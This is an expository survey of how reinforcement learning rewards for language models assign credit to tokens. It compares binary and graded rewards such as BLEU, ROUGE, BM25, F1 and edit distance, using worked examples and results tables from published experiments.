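A graded reward separates good outputs from mediocre ones, but a score that arrives after the last token doesn't show which words were good. The direction that makes a text more probable is a sum with one term per token:

∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇log π(token t | x, earlier tokens)

Multiplying this sum by the rollout's advantage scales every term equally. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO therefore gives every token in a rollout the same advantage if the only reward comes at the end. When a rollout succeeds because of one good step, training also makes its filler more likely. The proof holds for both binary and graded rewards.

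### How comparing rollouts locates the useful words

In the three-document volcano collection, the discriminating query "volcano erupted" finds the target. The generic query, stripped of its common words, is "volcano picture", which differs by one word and misses the target. In a group of these two queries, the first gets an advantage of +1 and the second −1, whether the reward is the BM25 score or hit@1. Training therefore pushes the probability of "volcano" up for the first query and down for the second. Both queries start with that word after the same prompt, so these two pushes cancel exactly. The remaining push makes "erupted" more likely and "picture" less likely after "volcano".

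Two more queries make the comparison richer:

| Query | BM25 of target | Advantage from BM25 | hit@1 | Advantage from hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| volcano erupted | 0.659 | +0.42 | 1 | +0.58 |
| volcano picture | 0.214 | −1.35 | 0 | −1.73 |
| north erupted | 0.892 | +1.35 | 1 | +0.58 |
| north picture | 0.446 | −0.42 | 1 | +0.58 |

Under the BM25 reward, "volcano erupted" has a positive advantage, so that sample alone would make "volcano" more likely as a first word. Over the whole group, however, the average advantage is −0.46 for "volcano" and +0.46 for "north", so training shifts probability to "north". This is correct for this reward, because "north" adds 0.446 to the target's score and "volcano" adds only 0.214. A word that raises the score can therefore still lose probability if the alternatives raise it more.

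The binary hit@1 reward also favours "north" over "volcano", so it can help identify useful words too. But every query that starts with "north" succeeds, so hit@1 is the same whether the next word is "erupted" or "picture", whereas the BM25 score is higher with "erupted".

Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove a general version of this in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. When several rollouts share an opening, GRPO's update is the same as if that opening had its own reward, equal to the average reward of those rollouts. The proof assumes that each batch is used for only one update and that every token has equal weight. The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so "volcano" would have twice as much weight in a two-word query as in a four-word one, and the pushes would no longer cancel.

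Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, using groups of 6 and 36 rollouts, and report that rollouts in a group often began with the same tokens. They found that correcting for how many rollouts share each stretch of tokens roughly doubled the speed of training. Once a rollout diverges from all the others, though, each of its remaining tokens gets that rollout's advantage.

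Later tokens have to rely on averaging over many groups. As Mishra and colleagues note, the final reward is an unbiased but noisy sample of a token's value, meaning the reward the policy can expect after writing that token. A rough calculation shows how much noise there is. Suppose a text has m places where a useful word appears half the time, independently of the others, and each such word adds the same amount δ to the reward. To judge one word, compare the average reward of the n/2 rollouts that contain it with that of the n/2 that don't. The other words give the reward a variance of (m − 1)δ²/4, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of δ · √((m − 1)/n). For the word's effect to be twice this error, n must be

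4 · (m − 1)

Finding the useful words takes 76 rollouts for a 20-word text and about 1,200 for a 300-word text. Training doesn't need that many for every prompt, because the model can learn from similar choices on other prompts. But the number needed still grows with the length of the text, even when the reward gives partial credit for the text as a whole.

### Which rewards split into words?

If a reward is a sum with one term per word, a trainer can credit each word with its own term and avoid most of this averaging. Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, analyse BLEU this way. The rest of the comparison below follows from the formulas and is not a published result.

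When the model writes the query, a BM25 score can be divided exactly among the query's words, because the score is a sum over those words and in Lucene no word's share depends on the others. In an engine with k3 = 8, each repetition of a word counts for less, so a fourth "volcano" would add about 55% as much as the first, but the shares still add up to the score. If a word spans several tokens, the trainer can assign the word's share to its last token.

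Rewarding each word by its exact share of the BM25 score does not always improve the target's rank. "Volcano" raises the competitor's score more than the target's, so a per-word reward would encourage the word more precisely without bringing the target any closer to first place. BM25 also gives no score to text outside the query. The query rewriter of Jiang and colleagues writes its reasoning before the query, so credit for that reasoning still has to come from comparing rollouts.

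When the model writes the document, the BM25 score is harder to divide among the words, because saturation and the length adjustment make each word's share depend on the rest of the text.

ROUGE recall can almost be split into a separate reward for each word. Its denominator is the number of n-grams in the reference, which the output can't change, so each match adds a fixed amount. The reference here has eight words, so the first four words of "the volcano in the picture" each add 1/8 to ROUGE-1 recall, while "picture" adds nothing. A third "the" would also add nothing, because clipping counts a word only as many times as it appears in the reference. A word's reward can therefore depend on the words before it. For ROUGE-2, a trainer also has to decide which word in a matching pair gets the credit, for example by always giving it to the second.

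BLEU can't be divided into per-word contributions that add up to the score, because it uses a geometric mean and a brevity penalty. If the output and the reference are both "police killed the gunman", BLEU is 1. Replacing any one of the four words with a wrong one reduces unsmoothed BLEU to 0. Measured this way, each word contributes 1, so the contributions sum to 4 even though the score is 1.

With hit@1, by contrast, a word's value depends on the other words in the query and on the competing documents. The query "north erupted" ranks the target first, but so would either word alone, so removing one word doesn't change the reward and each seems to be worth 0. In "volcano erupted", removing "erupted" loses the whole reward. This is also true of reciprocal rank and nDCG, where a word's value depends on the same things.

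Cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings does not split into a term for each word either, but a trainer can compare embeddings word by word. Schmidt and Hofmann do this with BERT, a network that computes a vector for each word from the word itself and the text on both sides of it, and average the similarities over the output. Each word therefore contributes a share of the reward, but a later word can change an earlier word's share, so no share is final until the text is complete.

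Another way around the problem is to replace BLEU with a reward that is a sum of scores for each word. *Generative Bridging Network in Neural Sequence Prediction* (2017) gives each word 1.0 if it completes a four-word sequence in the reference, 0.6 for three words, 0.3 for two and 0.1 for one. "Police kill the gunman" then earns 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. But "the" gets 0.1 here and 0.6 in the correct sentence, so part of the penalty for writing "kill" falls on the words after it.

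### Paying each token for the change in the score

A metric that doesn't split can still produce a reward at every token. The trainer scores each prefix of the output, meaning its first t tokens, and pays token t for the change:

r(t) = R(first t tokens) − R(first t − 1 tokens)

Adding these up over a text of T tokens gives

[R(1) − R(0)] + [R(2) − R(1)] + … + [R(T) − R(T − 1)] = R(T) − R(0)

where R(t) is short for the score of the first t tokens. Every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and an empty text scores 0, so the total is the ordinary score of the full text. The credit moves between tokens while the objective, and with it the best policy, stays the same. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, used this scheme to train translation models on BLEU.

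How sensible the payments are depends on the metric. These are the increments for a perfect output, with BLEU smoothed:

| Metric | police | killed | the | gunman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BLEU without brevity penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU with brevity penalty | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Schmidt and Hofmann point out the problem in the second row, where precision is already perfect after one correct word, so the remaining words get no reward for being correct. The brevity penalty spreads reward across the later words, but only because the prefix is getting longer.

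*Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Reinforced Agent for Medical Image Report Generation* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2018) is an early example of incremental rewards in longer texts. The system writes chest X-ray reports, and for each sentence one module chooses between retrieving a template and having a second module write a new sentence. The reward was based on CIDEr, an n-gram measure that gives distinctive phrases more weight. The choosing module was rewarded for how much each sentence raised the report's CIDEr, and the writing module for how much each word raised its sentence's CIDEr. In the results table, reinforcement learning raised CIDEr from 2.800 to 2.895 on a set of Chinese reports, a gain of 0.095, but the paper's text gives the gain as 0.73. Li and colleagues didn't compare this method with a single reward for the whole report, so the experiment can't show whether the increments helped.

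There is a reason to expect little from them. A token can only affect what comes after it, so its weight in the update is normally the sum of the increments from that token onwards. By the same cancellation, this sum is

R(full text) − R(tokens before t)

The score of the earlier tokens doesn't depend on token t, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. If a trainer adds up all the increments in a rollout before computing GRPO's advantage, the sum is the final score, so the increments have no effect.

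Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this directly on three translation tasks, averaging at least five runs for each setting:

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| BLEU at the end | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Incremental BLEU | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |

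The differences of 0.01 to 0.02 BLEU points are negligible. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the average reward at each step and used its predictions as a baseline. This baseline may already have removed any noise that the increments could have removed.

Bahdanau and colleagues reported moderate gains from increments. Their method trains a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each possible next token, partly from its own estimates for the following step. With only a final reward, information about success passes back through those estimates one token at a time, while increments give the critic a learning signal at every position. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the learning rule.

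Discounting is another exception. Li and colleagues gave later increments less weight than immediate ones, so the sum no longer cancels and the average gradient changes. Each word then gets credit mainly for its immediate effect, which reduces noise but undervalues words whose benefit comes only later.

### Token-level credit for document identifiers

Early tokens matter a great deal in generative document retrieval. The model learns a written identifier for each document, such as "pharmacy technician salaries www.glassdoor.com", and responds to a query by writing one. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sequence-level and token-level rewards on this task, using GRPO for both.

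Their token-level reward relies on the network's internal state, the vector from which it predicts the next token. At each position, the reward is the cosine similarity between the model's state and the state of a frozen copy that has been fed the correct identifier. Each token beyond the correct length costs 0.5, and if the whole identifier is right, every token gets a bonus of 2. The program then computes advantages separately at each position across eight candidates. The figures are the percentage of queries for which the right document came first:

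| Training | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.11 | 42.26 |
| Sequence-level reward | 39.10 | 48.80 |
| Token-level reward | 39.60 | 50.02 |

On Natural Questions, the sequence-level reward accounts for 6.5 of the 7.8 points gained. The paper gives no significance test for the remaining 1.3-point difference between the two rewards.

It is also unclear whether that difference comes from better credit assignment. In the paper's formulas, the state at position t depends only on the tokens before t. The cosine term therefore rewards the token at t according to how good the earlier tokens were, and would be the same whichever token the model wrote there. Under random sampling, such a term would act as a baseline and mostly average out. That argument holds only loosely here, because the candidates come from beam search, which keeps the most probable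 identifiers.

In one of the paper's examples, training moved the right document from ninth place to first for the query "how much does a pharmacy tech make?" The largest change was in the first token, "pharmacy", whose probability rose from 0.523 to 0.855. This token is the most important because choosing it cuts the number of possible identifiers from 8,980 to 8. But all eight candidates have the same state before the first token, so the cosine term can't distinguish them there, and only the bonus for a correct identifier can.

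Zhao and colleagues also trained a version with PPO, in which a token's credit includes rewards at later positions. This version put the right document first for 39.35% of MS MARCO queries and 49.27% of Natural Questions queries, slightly below the GRPO version on both.

### Credit for separate searches

In multi-step search, the natural unit of credit is a whole query. A model may need several searches to answer one question, and a reward for the final answer alone treats three good searches followed by a wrong answer as a complete failure. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, address this by averaging two scores:

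R = (exact match + recall) / 2

Exact match is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of the needed documents that the model found across all its searches. A rollout that answers wrongly now gets 0.5 if it found every needed document and 0 if it found none.

Goel and colleagues describe this signal as "step-aware", but the reward is still one number per rollout. Within a rollout, GRPO gives the same advantage to a search that found the documents, a search that found nothing and a wrong final answer. Good searches become more likely only because rollouts that contain them tend to score higher.

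Qwen2.5-7B was trained on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several documents, and compared with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the answer. Accuracy rose from Search-R1's 25.4% to 31.7% on MuSiQue, and from 29.8% to 44.1% on HotpotQA, which was not in the training data. Recall rose from 53.8% to 60.5% on MuSiQue and from 56.3% to 72.1% on HotpotQA. Adding synthetic training questions raised accuracy to 34.5% on MuSiQue and 48.3% on HotpotQA.

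The runs without synthetic questions are the fairer comparison, but they also limit GRPO's updates differently, and Search-R1's training was prone to collapse. Some of the gain may therefore come from more stable training, so the experiment can't show how much the recall term contributed.

Recall could be used to credit each search separately, because it never falls as the model finds more documents. If a question needs four documents and three searches find two, none and one of them, recall rises by 0.5, 0 and 0.25. A trainer could credit each search with its own increase plus those of later searches, since an early result often supplies a name needed for a later query. Goel and colleagues leave feedback on individual steps to future work.

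## When there is an exact right answer, does partial credit speed up learning?

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is exactly right and also measure how close a wrong answer came. Partial credit for close answers might speed up learning by letting the model improve before its first success. It might also reward near misses so highly that the model never learns to produce the right answer. Most experiments that compare partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards report a score after a fixed amount of training, which doesn't separate how fast the model learned from how good it could eventually become.

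### When successes are rare at the start

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a single film quote: "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". Their binary reward is 1 if the output contains the quote exactly, minus up to 0.5 for extra text, and 0 otherwise. Their graded reward is

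R = max(0, 1 − D / n)

where D is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the quote, and n is the length of the longer of the two. An output that stops after "chocolates" lacks 36 of the quote's 68 characters, so it earns 0.47.

The table gives the share of outputs that contained the quote:

| Model | Before training | After binary reward | After graded reward |
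|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |

Partial credit raised the final success rate only for the two models that started between 0.3% and 0.5%. Qwen3-8B did not learn from either reward. Qwen2-7B succeeded often enough to learn from either one, but it made no progress for about 40 steps with the binary reward.

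Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently graded and accurate reward can teach behaviour the starting model almost never shows. The quote experiment supports this for a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts, but not for one that never succeeded in 10,000. The second model may have failed to learn because the formula gives long outputs very low rewards. An unrelated answer of 1,000 characters can score at most 0.068.

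However, when Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the quote, so that it started at 14%, the graded reward left it below the 98.7% it reached with the binary reward. They suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the last details right. An output that is perfect except for an apostrophe in "you're" scores 0.986 under the graded reward and zero under the binary one.

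Their other experiment used a single problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics exam. The task was to find the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and the binary reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117. For the graded reward, a judge model with 32 billion parameters checked for five steps of the solution. The rewards for these steps ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, with later steps worth more, and the reward for a correct final answer was 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on the binary reward and 92.2% after training on the graded reward.

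The effect is large, but the conditions were ideal. The training and the test used the same problem, and Clay and colleagues designed the five steps around its solution. Training on thousands of problems would require a way to recognise useful progress on each one.

They also tried the graded reward on a version of the model they had first trained to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. The five steps together earn exactly 0.6, as does the answer 118, which counts one solution twice. Only the correct answer earns more, so the model seems to have earned nearly all the available partial credit.

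### Short answers to questions

Exact matching is a cruder test of success in question answering, because a right answer can have several wordings. If the reference is "20 June 1837", the answer "June 20, 1837" fails an exact match. A common graded alternative is word-level F1, the same measure as the F1 version of ROUGE-1. The reordered date correctly scores 1, but "20 June 1836" scores 0.67 despite being wrong. Switching to F1 therefore both accepts other wordings of a right answer and gives credit to some wrong answers.

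Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, compared F1 with two binary rewards. One required an exact match, and the other required only that the answer contain the reference somewhere. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base to search Wikipedia and answer about 8,100 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions that need several facts. Bamboogle, a third set, served only as a test. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference:

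| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (binary) | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Contains the reference (binary) | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 (graded) | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The paper reports that F1 improved on exact match by up to 52.6% on average, a relative gain equal to 20.9 percentage points. But the looser binary reward gained 19.8 points over exact match, so most of the improvement didn't require partial credit. The table's measure favours the looser reward because it applies the same test. When measured by exact matches, the averages are 36.3% for the exact match reward, 50.5% for the looser binary reward and 53.0% for F1, so the looser reward still achieves most of the gain.

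Strictness may not explain the rest. The exact-match model did nearly as well as the others on HotpotQA but failed on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although it trained on both. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 29.0% of its answers matched the reference exactly and 29.0% contained it, so almost all its failures were wrong answers rather than right ones with a few extra words. The run may have gone badly for some other reason.

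The rewards also differed in scale. Both binary rewards were either 1 or −1, F1 ranged from 0 to 1, and a badly formatted output lost 2 points under all of them. This penalty was twice the range of the F1 reward but equal to the range of the binary rewards.

A comparison with repeated runs comes from Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, who describe the R1-Searcher comparison as a single-seed one. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue with GRPO and five rollouts per question. Only the reward varied. It was exact match, F1, or F1 with a floor, which paid 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer that shared no words with the reference. Each reward had three runs with different random seeds. The table gives the average share of exact matches on seven question sets, for the best checkpoint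 within 180 steps:

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (binary) | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 (graded) | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with floor (graded) | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The untrained model scored 0.092. The binary reward came last with every seed, even though it rewards exactly what the test measured. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last all three times in 1 of 27 experiments, and the same reward, whichever it was, would come last all three times in 1 of 9. Jayadas and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions. They acknowledge that this could produce gaps as small as those for seeds 42 and 43, where plain F1 led by 1.2 and 1.9 points.

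Jayadas and colleagues propose that the cause is zero-variance groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward. In the first ten training steps, between 4.5% and 4.8% of rollouts matched the answer exactly. At that rate, at least 78% of groups of five would contain no match, and the model would learn nothing from them under the binary reward. With 16 rollouts per question, as in R1-Searcher, the share of groups with no match could be as low as 46%, so larger groups might also have helped. Jayadas and colleagues did not record the variance within groups, but the gradient was smallest under the binary reward with every seed.

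Partial credit may have helped mainly by teaching the model to finish its rollouts. On questions that needed several facts, the model left 22.8% of rollouts unfinished after training on exact match, 12.7% after F1 and 5.0% after F1 with the floor. Exact match gives the same reward of 0 for a wrong answer as for no answer, so a model that rarely answers correctly gains little by finishing. Among finished rollouts with two searches, the model trained on exact match was the most accurate, at 0.386 compared with 0.378 for F1 and 0.341 for F1 with the floor. This comparison probably favors exact match somewhat, because the model trained on it may have finished mostly the easier questions.

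If F1 helps mainly by getting the model to finish its answers, a small reward for any well-formed answer might provide most of the same benefit. The experiment can't settle this because it did not test exact match combined with the 0.1 floor.

However, F1 does not always encourage answers. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), a model trained on F1 increasingly gave no answer, and according to Jayadas and colleagues it ended up performing worse than a model trained on exact match. Deducting 0.1 for a rollout without a search and 0.1 for one without an answer fixed the training and put F1 ahead. The paper attributes the failure to a missing answer receiving the same zero as a wrong one. But this is also true of exact match, which gives zero even more often, so it doesn't explain why F1 in particular failed. Jayadas and colleagues' plain F1 reward also gave missing and wrong answers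 the same zero, and it did not cause a collapse.

How accurately the reward separates right answers from wrong ones may matter more than how many values it can take. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports much better results with rewards from a fairly weak language-model judge than with F1. A judge can accept the right date when it is worded differently and reject a wrong date that shares two of three words with the right one.

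### Putting paragraphs back in order

Word overlap is only a rough guide to whether an answer is right. Ordering tasks have a cleaner measure of closeness. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed K paragraphs from a long document, shuffled them and trained a model to say which paragraph belonged in which gap. The binary reward paid 1 for the exact order. The graded reward was

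R = (gaps filled correctly) / K

provided that the answer used every paragraph once, and 0 otherwise. Simple counting shows how differently the two rewards treat a model that guesses at random:

| Paragraphs removed | Chance of the exact order | Chance that at least one of 8 guesses is exact | Average graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 99.6% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 29% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 1.1% | 0.17 |
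| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 0.02% | 0.13 |

With two missing paragraphs, the binary and partial-credit rewards are identical, because either both paragraphs are in the right place or neither is. With eight, a random guesser would almost never earn the binary reward. Xiao and colleagues trained on 14,000 documents with GRPO, using eight rollouts each, and moved gradually from two missing paragraphs to eight. The model therefore trained first on orders it had a fair chance of getting right, which should make a binary reward more workable.

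Xiao and colleagues measured the results with RULER, a set of artificial tasks that test how well a model uses long texts. The two rewards led to similar scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the binary reward led to much lower scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. They suspect that rare rewards made training unstable.

Another possible explanation is that this kind of training easily damages Qwen. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on 5,000 documents with a single value of K. Llama's RULER score rose from 58.8 to about 64 whichever value they chose, while Qwen's fell from 68.9 to about 65. The drop was just as large with K = 2, where the binary and graded rewards are the same. Qwen's poor result with the binary reward may therefore be partly due to the model's fragility, as well as to rare successes.

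RULER also measures transfer to other tasks, not how well the models learned to order paragraphs. The paper does include learning curves for the ordering task, in which the graded score rises earlier than the exact one. But both curves come from the main training of the Qwen model, which used the graded reward, so they show only that partly correct orders came before fully correct ones, not how quickly a model would have learned from the binary reward.

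### A case where partial credit did worse

Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-SQL*, found the opposite when they trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions from a database. The model first retrieves the columns that seem relevant, then writes an SQL query using only those columns. Reinforcement learning trains both steps at once, and the reward for the query-writing step is always binary, based on whether the query returns the right result.

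For the retrieval job, they compared two rewards. During training, a program keeps a pool of column sets that the model's own successful queries have used. The binary reward pays 1, minus up to 0.5 for a long output, if the retrieved columns are exactly the most frequent set in the pool. The graded reward is

R = coverage − 0.5 · noise

Coverage is the share of a set's columns that were retrieved, using the set in the pool with the highest share. Noise is the share of retrieved columns that are not in any set in the pool.

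The test was BIRD Dev, 1,534 questions about realistic databases. The retrieval column of the table gives the percentage of questions that a separate, fixed model answered correctly using the retrieved columns:

| Training | Retrieval | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Binary retrieval reward | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| Graded retrieval reward | 62.3 | 62.1 |

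The binary reward raised the retrieval score by 2.7 points. The graded reward raised it by 0.8 points but lowered the full pipeline's score by 1.5. With 1,534 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the difference in retrieval could be due to chance. The 3.2-point difference between the two pipelines is less likely to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that partial credit led the model to settle for plausible but incomplete sets of columns. The graded reward also has no length penalty and can give full credit to answers with surplus columns, which the binary reward rejects. Suppose the pool contains two sets, {name, city, year} and {name, city, date, country}. Retrieving only "name" and "city" scores 0.67, but retrieving all five columns scores 1, because they cover a whole set and each of them appears in the pool. The two rewards therefore set different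 goals, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of partial credit.

Their other explanation is that, in joint training, the graded reward can produce updates more often than the binary reward for query writing because it leaves fewer zero-variance groups. It can't dominate just by being larger, because GRPO normalises the rewards for each job separately. Chen and colleagues measured the gradient from retrieval at about twice the size of the gradient from query writing for much of the middle and late training.

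This could explain why the pipeline got worse, since both jobs use the same network and retrieval updates could interfere with query writing. It doesn't explain why retrieval improved so little, because the job with the larger gradient should benefit. The flaws in the graded formula seem a better explanation for that. Scaling the two gradients to equal size would help separate the causes, but the paper reports no such run.

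### Why the results differ

Starting success rates account for much of the disagreement. Partial credit helped most on the film quote when the model succeeded less than once in 200 attempts. In the database experiment, the binary reward's target was a set of columns the model had already used successfully. Chen and colleagues also kept only training questions on which 2 to 14 of 16 trial queries succeeded, which largely removed the problem of rare success that partial credit is supposed to solve.

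The choice of target mattered even among binary rewards. When the target was the set of columns that a reference query used, scores fluctuated early in training, improved clearly only near the end and finished 0.6 points lower. A trainer who can move the target closer to what the model already does may need less partial credit.

The starting rate can't be the only factor, though. With a binary reward, Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9% on the film quote, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to only 10.2% on the mathematics problem. The models differ, but so does the required output length. The quote has 14 words, whereas the problem requires a long derivation, which makes credit harder to assign.

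It also matters whether only the right answer earns the highest graded reward. That holds for edit distance and for paragraph order, where the best wrong order of eight paragraphs earns 0.75, but not for the column reward. Even when it holds, the last improvement has to raise the reward enough for the model to learn it. An apostrophe in the film quote was worth 0.014, while the last step in the mathematics problem was worth 0.4.

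### Faster learning or a better final model?

If a binary reward only delays learning, the model needs more training, but if it limits the final model, the reward has to be replaced. The clearest example of delay is Qwen2-7B, which fell about 40 steps behind on the film quote and then learned it almost perfectly. *Search-P1* (2026) reports a similar effect for formatting rewards in search training. Training converged much faster with a lenient format reward than with a strict one, which gave zero for any violation and so stayed near zero while the model still made frequent errors.

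For the small search agents, the answer is less clear. Jayadas and colleagues were able to continue only one seed to about step 310. Its exact-match score rose from 0.249 to 0.318, ahead of F1 with the floor (0.309) but behind plain F1 (0.352). With another seed, 50 more steps did not improve on the best score, reached at step 180. The plain F1 run was also still improving when it ended, so neither reward had reached its limit.

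## How good a training signal is n-gram overlap with a reference text?

Explanations, letters and stories have no exact answer that a program can check. A trainer can instead collect one good answer to each prompt as a reference and reward the policy for sharing n-grams with it. This overlap takes little compute to calculate and usually gives partial credit. But two good answers may share few phrases, and a bad answer can contain many phrases from a good one.

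### A short history: captions and translations

Researchers first used n-gram overlap as a reward for image captioning and translation, with networks far smaller than today's language models. The networks learned to predict the next word of a human-written text from the correct words before it. At test time they had to continue from their own words, including any mistakes, and researchers scored the results with overlap measures that they had not used in training. Reinforcement learning addressed both problems by training the network on its own texts, with the test measure as the reward.

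In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained captioning networks this way on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. Their main reward was CIDEr, the n-gram measure that gives distinctive phrases more weight. The baseline was the score of the network's normal output, the caption it produces by taking the most probable word at every step. Training made a sampled caption more probable only if it scored higher than that caption. On the official test server, four of these networks combined reached a CIDEr score of 114.7, compared with 104.9 for the previous best system.

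They also trained one of their simpler networks with each of four measures in turn as the reward. One of these, METEOR, gives credit for synonyms as well as exact matches. The table's first row gives the network's scores after next-word prediction alone, and the other rows give the change in those scores after training on each reward.

| Training reward | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
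| None (starting scores) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each reward produced the best result on its own measure, and training on METEOR worsened results on the other three measures. The networks clearly learned what the reward measured. These numbers are weaker evidence that the captions improved, since all four measures compare words with the same human captions.

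In translation the gains were much smaller. Training on BLEU added only 0.2 to 0.4 points in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and some researchers doubted that the reward caused even gains that small. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the reward with a constant and saw a similar improvement. A constant contains no information about quality, so they suspected that training was mostly making already probable words more probable. They also argued that the method could help only where the network was already close to the right translation. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the tests under a wider range of settings and found evidence that the reward does matter, particularly with more exploration and suitable scaling.

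If the obstacle is starting too far from a good output, large pretrained models should mostly remove it, because they write fluent text and often produce a decent answer within a few attempts. Chang and colleagues credit their success with BLEU to stronger starting models, better references written by other language models, and better training algorithms, but they did not test these causes separately.

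### Does a higher BLEU score mean a better answer?

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked BLEU against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They took 889 comparisons and had several language models write reference answers to the same prompts. The table shows how often each rule chose the answer the person preferred. The reward models are networks trained on human comparisons, and they score answers without a reference.

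| Rule | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| Higher BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, so the gap to BLEU is between 1.4 and 3.4 points. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. BLEU seems to come close to the reward models on this test, though choosing the longer answer achieves much of the same agreement.

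Part of the signal comes from facts and format shared with the reference. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred answer scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the preferred answer had the same two language headings and the number 6.1 as the reference.

Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues added references, up to five. Extra references make BLEU more tolerant of different wordings and lengths. But the rise is partly due to which references they added. Their sets of two and three references left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they added only in the set of four. A single reference from that model already gave more than 72% agreement, so four more references raised agreement by about two points at most.

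The choice of reference writer made a bigger difference. References from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, gave 60.9% agreement, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references gave only 69.5%. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference writers, agreement fell as the difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78.

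BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning in a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, while it came closest to the reward models on writing and code. Chang and colleagues suggest that it struggles with mathematics because equivalent expressions can look too different. BLEU gives little credit to an answer that ends in "x = 0.5" when the reference ends in "x = 1/2", and a wrong derivation can score well by sharing nearly every phrase with a correct one.

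### Training a model on BLEU

Chang and colleagues started from 50,000 prompts with reference answers, most of them writing tasks. They ran the untrained model on every prompt and kept the 5,000 with the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and smoothed BLEU as the reward. A language model judged the results on four sets of difficult user requests. The table gives the average score out of 100, and "imitation" means supervised training to reproduce the references word by word.

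| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
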